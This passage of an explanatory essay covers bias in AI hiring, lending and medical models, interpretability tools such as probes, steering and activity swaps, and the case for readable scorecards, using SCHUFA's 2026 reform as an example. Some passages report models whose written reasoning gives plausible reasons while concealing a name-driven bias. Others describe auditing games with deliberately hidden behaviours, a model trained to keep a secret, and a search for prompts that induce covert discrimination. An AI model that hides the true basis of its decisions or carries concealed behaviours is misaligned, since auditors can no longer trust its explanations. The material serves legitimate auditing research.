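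Then Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The largest gap across all the models was 12 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it.

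Asking three commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for any mention of race or gender, and had GPT-4o search it too, but found none. They also looked closely at the reasoning for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name, and found no mention of race or gender there either.

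One of these CVs described about 20 years in IT, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and described the skills as transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection and gave the same military background as a reason. Each explanation is plausible by itself, like the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they hadn't chosen, so a manager who read only one would have no cause to suspect bias.

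A model's written reasons sometimes reveal a bias. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment only after they added the patient's background. In 30 of them, it gave that background as a reason. An auditor should ask for a model's reasons, but if they don't mention gender, she can't treat that as evidence that gender made no difference.

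### What a probe can establish

To look further, a researcher needs to see the model's internal activity. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network updates these lists, and the numbers from the last layer determine the next word.

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers. To look for gender, she could run 1,000 CVs through the model, half with women's names and half with men's, and record the list of numbers, h, at one layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed. She then searches for weights w and a constant c so that

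w · h + c

is positive for men and negative for women as often as possible. Finally, she tries the probe on CVs with names it hasn't met. If it gets 95% of them right, that layer holds information about gender in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

Even if a probe can detect gender in a model's activity, the model may not use that information. When the text contains "she", we should expect the activity to hold some trace of it. Similarly, even if one model can guess customers' sex from credit card data, another model given the same data may not use their sex to make its decisions. Researchers therefore combine probes with tests that change the activity to see whether the output changes. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) does this in a study of cues to race and ethnicity.

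Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, give a good example of information inside a model that doesn't normally affect its decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, and its decisions differed for only 22 pairs. However, the average difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions grew from almost nothing at the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last layer, then dropped to about 8 at the last.

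They then added multiples of this average difference to the activity, a technique called steering. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all of the 32 approvals they tested for White-sounding names into refusals. Steering applications with Black-sounding names the other way rarely turned a refusal into an approval. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the decisions for Black-sounding names were the easiest to change. Adding differences between two sets of White-sounding names had much less effect, so the result wasn't just a response to unfamiliar names.

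Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, conclude that testing outputs isn't enough. Steering supports this only weakly, because no real application would shift the model's activity by 40 times the usual difference. Their stronger evidence comes from using a second language model to search for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective prompt told the model to favour applicants whose names and regions suggested "social credibility". With that prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with White-sounding names and 10.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

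That result shows how fragile the fairness was, but an auditor could have found it from outputs alone by trying the same prompt. The internal signal adds a reason to keep trying prompts after the first test finds no bias.

### Removing a gender direction

If activity differs between texts about men and texts about women, a researcher can try to remove the difference. She averages the activity for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of one, is the gender direction u. She then moves the activity v for every new text to a neutral point along that direction:

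v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the text's position along the gender direction, and b is halfway between the positions of the two averages.

Suppose each token has only two numbers. The average is (6, 8) for texts about men and (0, 0) for texts about women. The difference has a length of 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8), the averages lie at 10 and 0 along it, and b is 5. A new CV with activity (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, on the male side. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.8, 3.4), which lies at 5. Every other CV also ends up at 5, so a later layer can no longer use this direction to distinguish men from women.

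Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every token and every layer, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. They calculated the directions from invented scenarios, then tested the edit on real CVs. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the directions came from scenarios that stated race more directly.

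The edit had side effects. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a standard test of general knowledge, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points. It also accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic set-up, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attributed such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if a model favours one half of the candidates by 12 points, raising the other half to the same level lifts the average by only 6 points, not 13.5, so the edit must have changed something else as well.

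Information about gender may remain in a model after one direction is removed. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed this in 2019 for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. Other researchers had removed the gender direction from them, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had originally been most strongly associated with one gender or the other and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original association of the rest correctly 89% of the time, down from 98% before the removal. The classifier still worked because words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" remained close to each other.

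Later methods can prevent any linear probe from recovering gender by making the average activity identical for men and women, but nonlinear methods may still recover it. Suppose one number in the activity is always 0 for women and either 1 or −1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so a straight line fitted to the data would be flat, but a neural network can learn to identify everyone's sex by checking whether the number is 0.

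This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because they were trying to stop gender from affecting interview decisions, not to erase it from the model, and they measured those decisions. But a company can't assume the edit will work for a different task. Karvonen and Marks report that when Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan made a similar attempt to erase race from two smaller models, it roughly halved the bias and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

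### Swapping activity between two runs

Copying activity from one run of a model into another is a more direct test of cause. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used this method to find where OLMo-7B, an open language model, represents a patient's gender. When they asked the model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the US.

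They first ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activity at the last word. Next they ran the request for a patient with multiple sclerosis, but at one layer and one token they overwrote the activity with the saved numbers. If the model became more likely to write "Male", that place in the network affected the patient's gender. They measured the effect as

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the swap and p* the probability after it. If the swap raised the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score would be 0.47/0.94 = 0.5, meaning that it had covered half the distance to certainty.

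Ahsan and colleagues tried this at each layer and token and found that the effect was concentrated in the middle of the network, at layer 18, on the last part of the disease's name. Copying the activity unchanged had little effect on the finished descriptions. Doubling it made every patient described a man and changed little else in the description.

Activity saved from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer" worked just as well. It also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. The model therefore seems to represent maleness in a general way that doesn't depend on the word "male". Race was harder to locate, and changing it required swaps at several layers at once.

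Ahsan and colleagues then applied the method to 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety. They removed every word that indicated gender, inserted male or female activity, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activity. In a second test, on a single case of a patient with a cough, gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in the model's ranked list.

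Writing the patient's gender in the prompt was alone enough to produce a 3.6-point gap in depression risk, so an output test would have measured the bias just as well. The swap also showed where in the network gender acts, but that finding needs caution because the researchers had to double the activity. Their result shows that this part of the network *can* control gender, but not how much it does in ordinary use. They also studied only one fairly small model.

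### Features that people can label

Probes and swaps require a researcher to decide in advance to look for gender. Sparse features may let her discover what a model responds to. The individual numbers in a model's activity are hard to read because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

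h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. The training program adjusts the patterns so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the strengths are zero. A person then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature. Setting a feature's strength to zero switches that feature off.

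Marks et al. (2024) used this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to repair a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They had deliberately trained it on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could do well just by detecting gender. They found the features that most affected its answers and examined what each responded to. Some responded to words about medicine or academic life, which are fair clues to an occupation. Others responded to "he" or to women's names, and the researchers switched those off.

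In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), the repaired classifier got 88.5% of occupations right on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Its answers matched the person's gender 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. For the combination of gender and occupation it handled worst, it was right only 76% of the time. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which picks out features differently, also brought the match with gender close to 50%.

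Of these tools, this comes closest to reading a scorecard and crossing out a line. Switching off individual neurons worked less well, even with help from the balanced test data. But an auditor can only switch off features that are on the list. Tripathy and Buckmann examined four layers of Gemma 3 with lists of about 16,000 features and found none that corresponded to race, although their steering had shown that the model's activity carried information about race. That information may be spread thinly over many features, or the lists may be too short. *Decoding Dark Matter* found that a more specialised list picked up features that a general one had left unexplained. Failing to find a gender feature therefore does not show that the model ignores gender.

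### Whether inside access helps an auditor find more

Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether an auditor, often another language model, can uncover it with a given set of tools. *AuditBench* (2026) found that the best tools using only the model's outputs beat every tool that read its internal activity. Five tools with access to the model's internals raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, but made almost no difference for another.

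*Pando* (2026) suggests a reason. When a model explained its own behaviour truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as examining its internal activity. Examining the activity helped only with tools that separated what affected the decision from everything else. A probe can find gender easily and still not make this separation, because gender is present in the activity whether or not it affects the decision.

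Looking inside a model is more promising when the model won't answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model trained to keep a secret refused to state a gender, but its internal activity during the refusal showed strong signals for "female". The hiring models' written reasoning also left out gender.

These games may be a poor guide to ordinary gender bias. The researchers planted the behaviours on purpose, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Karvonen and Marks came closer to an auditor's problem when they checked whether models that seemed fair in simple tests, but became biased with realistic prompts, had more active features for race and gender beforehand. They saw some sign of this, but they had few models and many ways to analyse them, and their attempts to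 predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. A reliable method of this kind could help a hospital detect a bias that its own test prompts had missed.

### When a model needs the patient's sex

Removing information about sex from a hiring model should do little harm if the edit changes nothing else, since sex is usually irrelevant to who should be hired. Medical models often have to take sex into account, because only men get prostate cancer, only women get pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy), and many other diseases are more common in one sex.

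Suppose equal numbers of men and women come to a clinic with the same symptoms, and 10% of them turn out to have multiple sclerosis. If 76% of those with the disease are women, a woman's risk is 2 × 10% × 0.76 = 15.2% and a man's is 4.8%. The table compares this with a model from which someone has deleted gender, and with one that assumes 94% of cases are women, as in OLMo's invented patients:

| | Woman's risk | Man's risk |
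|---|---|---|
| Actual | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Gender deleted | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gender exaggerated | 18.8% | 1.2% |

Both models are wrong, but deleting gender produces the larger error, 5.2 percentage points compared with 3.6. It would underestimate the risk for women, whom many such edits are meant to protect. The exaggeration is worse for men in another way, because it cuts their estimated risk to a quarter of the true figure, and a doctor might not test them at all. A hospital would want an edit that weakened the association to its real strength, which it would need patient data to measure. The US liver score's developers needed such data too, because they corrected a bias against women by adding sex to the formula.

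An auditor can read a model's internals and describe exactly how it treats gender, but this won't show which differences between men and women are real, or whether the model's treatment is a fault. Women do get more diagnoses of depression than men, so OLMo's gap of 3.5 points could be partly accurate. It could also reflect doctors' habits of diagnosis, as the old figures for heart attacks did. A model can also be an unreliable source of medical knowledge. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in their stroke models, but only 68 held in patients who joined the trial later. A simple statistical scan of the data did about as well once both lists had been checked against the training data.

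### How much of the model anyone understands

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that nobody can learn anything about how a neural network reaches an output. A researcher can now test a specific claim, such as whether the model's representation of gender at layer 18 changes a patient's estimated risk of depression, and can often weaken the effect. She still can't trace every step from a patient's notes to the answer, or show that gender doesn't influence the answer in some other way.

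This would help an auditor, but it would not be enough. In the London case, she could measure the gap with gender-swapped records, then swap activity inside Gemma to find where in the network the word "Mrs" starts to change the summary. If Google or the council edited the model, she could rerun the same records, along with some differently worded requests, to check that the gap had closed and the summaries were still accurate. This second round of output tests would be the main evidence for the repaired model.

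She would also need the model's weights. Ahsan and colleagues used OLMo because they couldn't look inside GPT-4, and Karvonen and Marks could test their edit only on open models. A hospital that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the supplier to do this work or let someone else do it. The tools are no use to a lender that scores applicants with boosted trees, since such a model has no layers of internal activity to probe, swap or edit.

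## Replacing the black box with a model people can read

A lender that uses boosted trees could also stop using them and score applicants with a model that people can read. Rudin argues that lenders, hospitals and courts should do this whenever they can. Her argument has four steps:

1. A black-box model makes high-stakes decisions harder to check and correct, and after-the-fact explanations don't solve this.
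2. An interpretable model avoids the problem, so an organisation has no good reason to prefer a black box that predicts no better.
3. For structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.
4. An organisation should therefore use an interpretable model for such decisions unless it has looked for one and found none as accurate.

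This is weaker than the argument set out at the start, because it allows a black box when nothing readable works as well.

Rudin also describes two practical problems with COMPAS, a tool used in the US to predict rearrest. First, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and some may not know this. If they had the formula, they could see what it leaves out. Second, staff have to enter more than 130 facts about each defendant. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

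Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. If 1% of entries were wrong, only about 3% of its three-entry forms would contain a mistake.

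A program found those rules by minimising

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searches like this used to be impractical, but this one took less than a minute.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin bases the third step on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give different accounts of the same killing. The set contains every model whose error is close to that of the best one:

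R = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ }

Here θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point.

The set can be large because data are limited and outcomes depend partly on luck. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one loses her job. No model can tell them apart in advance, so very different models can be about equally accurate.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the models a program could fit is in the set, and simple models are scattered randomly among them. With 5,000 simple models to try, the chance that at least one is in the set is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%. This doesn't prove that a good simple model exists, because simple models may not be scattered randomly. If default depended on a complicated combination of inputs, all 5,000 might fall outside the set.

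Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed the idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They estimated the size of the set on dozens of public datasets by sampling decision trees. Where it was large, different training methods tended to produce equally accurate models. A lender can use this as a quick test. If boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression all do about equally well on its data, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

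Simple models also carry less risk of fitting accidents in the training data. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard guarantee:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

M is the number of models the program could have chosen, n is the number of training cases, and the guarantee fails with probability at most δ. With 10,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points if the program chose from a million models, and 10.8 points if it chose from 10¹⁰⁰. These are worst cases, and complex models usually do much better than the guarantee.

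A large Rashomon set makes it harder to justify a decision by the model's accuracy. In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied linear models on the COMPAS data and found one that was 1% less accurate than the best but made the opposite prediction for 17% of people. A defendant in that 17% could fairly ask why the court used the model that counted against him. Rudin considers the choice an advantage, since an expert can pick the most sensible of several good models. A lender could also pick the fairest, such as the fairer of the two decision trees that Hurlin and colleagues trained. But someone has to defend the choice, and that is easier when people can read the models.

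### Additive models with a few pairs

A lender that finds a plain scorecard too crude can use an additive model with extra terms for a few pairs of inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Twenty-three inputs form 253 pairs, which is too many to read. The training program therefore fits the single-input terms first, ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeps the best few. The pneumonia model described earlier had ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

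People can read each pair as a small table. An earlier example added six points to the scorecard for applicants who had paid late and also used more than half of their credit limit. As a pair term, this is:

| | Uses half of the limit or less | Uses more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Never paid late | 0 | 0 |
| Has paid late | 0 | 6 |

Such a model has to be read with some care because a lender can divide the same scores among its terms in more than one way. The lender could add 3 points for any late payment and 3 for using more than half of the limit, and lower the starting value by 1.5. It would then put 1.5 in the top left and bottom right of the table and −1.5 in the other two cells. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but a late payment would appear to add 12 points instead of 9. The lender has to use one convention, or it could give two applicants with identical files different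 reasons.

Rudin also describes a long model that is still easy to explain. It is a list of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, such as "at least four bad past loans" or "credit history too short and at least one bad past loan". Even if the list has hundreds of rules, a refused applicant needs to read only the one that applied to her. (If two applied, she has to deal with both.)

### What readability costs in accuracy

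In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a contest using data on 10,459 people who had applied for a credit line secured on their home. Entrants had to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers told them to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team instead entered an additive model made of ten small regressions and won a special prize. Rudin reports that black boxes and readable models did equally well on these data.

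Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, repeated the comparison. They built a traditional scorecard with 16 inputs and tested it against boosted trees, random forests and other methods on 2,615 borrowers held out of training. To their surprise, the complex models did only slightly better than the scorecard. A logistic regression with smooth curves for 13 of its inputs performed best. The paper groups it with the machine learning methods, but it has the form of an additive model, so a lender could print the curves and read them.

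Anyone who reads the published scorecard can find something odd in it. More points mean lower risk. A borrower who owes money on 12 or 13 credit cards or similar accounts loses 25 points, but one who owes on 14 or more loses only 9. Someone who owes on 13 could therefore gain 16 points by borrowing on one more. Since 20 points double the predicted odds of repaying, those 16 points would raise them by 74%. Only about 1% of borrowers owe on 12 or 13 such accounts, so the jump is probably an accident of the data. A lender could quickly correct it on the scorecard, but might never notice it in a boosted model.

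One contest isn't enough to show that scorecards generally predict default as well as machine learning does. Bücker and colleagues attribute the scorecard's success partly to their own careful preparation and partly to FICO's having already condensed each credit history into 23 meaningful inputs. They cite several earlier studies in which machine learning predicted default better, and they expect its advantage to grow as lenders use rawer data, such as individual bank transactions.

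Broader tests have mostly supported Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, also from 2025, used a boosted model of LendingClub loans to choose the most useful inputs, then trained readable models on those alone. With 10 inputs instead of 87, the readable models did about as well as the boosted model.

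Neural networks designed for tables may change this. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases, it predicts new ones without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned boosted trees. In the developers' tests, a version released that November beat the boosted-tree program XGBoost, run at standard settings, on every small or medium-sized classification dataset. A count of wins doesn't show how large the gaps were, and a small gap may not matter to a lender. But TabPFN is even harder to read than boosted trees, so if the gaps are large, Rudin's third step will fail for more decisions.

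Her rule also needs a margin for how much less accurate a readable model can be. A readable model that is wrong about one more applicant in 100 makes 10,000 more mistakes per million applicants. For a lender, being able to find and fix faults like the jump on that card could easily matter more than those extra mistakes, but a hospital screening for cancer might decide differently.

Rudin adds that such comparisons usually hold the data fixed, while in practice people improve the data as they work. When she worked on New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the records and trying again.

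### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, after the Court of Justice rulings on credit scores, the German credit agency SCHUFA replaced its secret scoring system with one people can read. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. The new score uses 12 data points, down from about 250, according to Huertas, a financial services lawyer. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, notes that hardly anyone outside the agency knew exactly how it calculated the older scores. Secrecy was one reason, and complexity may have been another, since SCHUFA lists boosted trees as well as logistic regression among its scoring methods.

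Under the new system, SCHUFA gives each person between 100 and 999 points, the sum of her points on twelve criteria. Higher is better. Its descriptions of eight of them give these ranges:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100 (just settled) | 264 (none) |
| Inquiries about current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
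| Inquiries outside banking, past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Age of current address | 0 (up to 7 months) | 94 (20 years) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under 6 months) | 81 (15 years) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under 3 months) | 69 (20 years) |
| Real estate loan or guarantee | 0 (none) | 55 (has one) |
| Credit status | 0 (instalment loan open or ended badly) | 19 (instalment loan repaid) |

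The other four are worth up to 201 points together. Expatica, a website for foreign residents, gives 66 for new instalment loans, 61 for the longest remaining loan term and 38 for an identity check. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* adds 36 for the most recent credit line, which brings the total to 999.

A payment disruption is an undisputed debt that someone has left unpaid after at least two written reminders. While the debt remains unpaid, SCHUFA reports it instead of calculating a score. Once the person pays, she gets 100 points for this criterion, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. With full marks on everything else, her score would be 835, then 870, then 887. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years, and her score could then reach 999.

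SCHUFA says inquiries make up about 20% of its new score, down from 40% of the old score for banks. The published points are consistent with the new share, as SCHUFA awards up to 117 points for banking inquiries and up to 99 for others, together 21.6% of the maximum score of 999. Comparing credit cards on a website used to trigger a separate inquiry for each offer, but SCHUFA now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one.

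Anyone can also see where the score might be unfair. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not among its criteria, according to Biallo, a consumer finance publisher, but several of the criteria act as proxies for age. Someone who signs her first bank contract at 18 can't get full marks for its age until she is 38, or for the age of a credit card until she is at least 33. A 22-year-old who has just moved and opened her first account and card loses 244 points on these two criteria and her new address, so she can score at most 755 even if she has never missed a payment.

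SCHUFA gives 55 points to a person who has or guarantees a real estate loan. A wife who hasn't signed her husband's mortgage as a borrower or guarantor could miss these points, much as in the Apple Card case. People can read a formula and still leave a fault in it for years, as happened with the UK liver score.

### Whether the new score predicts as well

SCHUFA reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If this holds for everyone in its files, about 5.4 million people dropped at least one class. The figures show only how closely the new score agrees with the old one. To find out how well either predicts default, someone would have to compare both scores with what the same people later repaid.

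No independent test of this kind seems to have been published. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says the new score remains highly accurate and that tests by its business customers confirm this. Those customers lose money if the score is poor, so they have a reason to test it properly, but outsiders can't check their results. BaFin's *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) explains that the German financial regulator doesn't monitor credit agencies' calculations, so its supervision doesn't replace an independent test.

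At the time of the reform, SCHUFA said about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new score, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026, including 25 of the 100 largest. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching, so the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until a bank switches, it can still turn down an applicant based on an old score, even if she can calculate her new one herself.

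Even banks that switch can buy more than the twelve criteria. In September, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR revealed a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Companies could also buy up to 40 more data points, such as a person's number of loans. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan, but argues that SCHUFA squandered trust by promising full transparency while selling the separate score and extra data. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that SCHUFA rejected the criticism. The mortgage score suggests that twelve criteria aren't enough for every kind of loan, though it doesn't show how much accuracy the extra ones add.

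### What people complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analyses complaints that advice centres received from March to May. Some people couldn't understand why their score had fallen when nothing in their finances had changed. When they asked SCHUFA, they got general remarks about the method or no answer. One man could correct the age of his address only by paying for an official certificate.

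Others understood the criteria and objected to them. A man with more than €300,000 in savings and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings. Some people had lost points for moving to a cheaper bank, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to have trouble making payments.

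vzbv warns that advisers write up especially striking cases, so the complaints show nothing about how common such problems are. They do show that publishing a formula doesn't replace a staff that answers questions about individual files. But the man who asked about his flat could only object because SCHUFA had told him that his address counted. Under the old system, he might have known that his score was low without knowing what to dispute.

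### Whether readers catch mistakes

The case for readable models depends on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

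People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when those were good. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from how odd the apartment was. When the researchers pointed out the odd features, the disadvantage largely disappeared.

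The participants were members of the public pricing apartments online, so doctors or loan officers might do better. But other studies also found limits to how much readable models help. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) found that people understood black boxes with explanations about as well as interpretable models for two public policy decisions. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, data scientists often trusted the graphs of an additive model even though the researchers had planted faults in the data.

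This is a serious objection to giving a busy loan officer a scorecard and expecting her to catch its errors. It is weaker when a specialist reviews the model before anyone uses it. The doctors who noticed the asthma pattern were examining rules, not deciding in seconds whether to admit a patient. An organisation that switches to a readable model should therefore pay someone to read it and still test it on past cases.

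### Images and free text

A points scorecard can't interpret a mammogram from its pixels. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head to a typical sparrow's head and the feathers to a typical sparrow's feathers, then add up the similarities. The network calculates its prediction from these comparisons, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from.

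It is doubtful how well people can read these models, though. A person can see which two image patches the network compared but not why it rated them as similar. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make such a network match parts that look nothing alike.

In medicine, a more readable model can also be less accurate. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) built a simpler version that bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast, which a radiologist can look at. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. Under Rudin's rule, a hospital could therefore keep using Mirai.

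A hospital could have a language model pick out facts such as "lives alone" from free-text notes and put them into a readable score. Staff could check each fact against the notes, but they would also have to look for missing facts. If the model left out women's illnesses, as Gemma did in its summaries, the score would leave them out too.

### Gaming and trade secrets

SCHUFA used to keep its formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, as Basic Thinking (2022) reported. Rudin's answer to this concern is that a good score should be hard to game, because the way to raise it should be to become a safer borrower. Paying bills on time meets that test, but the new score also gives up to 81 points for keeping an unused credit card for 15 years, which does not. Some people told vzbv that they felt forced to avoid switching providers to protect their score, which costs them money without making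 them safer borrowers.

Bücker and colleagues describe a trickier case. Banks have often asked weak applicants to find a second person to share liability for the loan. In past data, loans with two debtors may therefore default more often, and a model trained on this data would raise an applicant's score if she removed the second debtor. An applicant who knew the formula could exploit this fault, but a bank employee could also find it by reading the formula and fix it before the model went into use.

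People do game a model when they know its rules. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how they used their phones. People who knew the formula changed their behaviour to earn more. A formula designed to account for these changes worked better than an ordinary one, so secrecy isn't the only defence against gaming.

The commercial objection is harder for Rudin to answer. A company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy, and customers may work out a short formula even if the company keeps it secret, so it has a reason to sell something complicated. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public. Unlike companies that sell only a model, SCHUFA could publish its formula and still have some protection from competitors, because a rival who copied it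 would lack the files on 68 million people.

Rudin therefore considers two possible laws. The stronger law would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, though a court might struggle to judge what counts as equally accurate. The weaker law would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could comply easily by training an additive model on data it already has. If such a law also covered existing scores, SCHUFA would have to publish how much better its secret mortgage score predicts default than a score that people can add up themselves.
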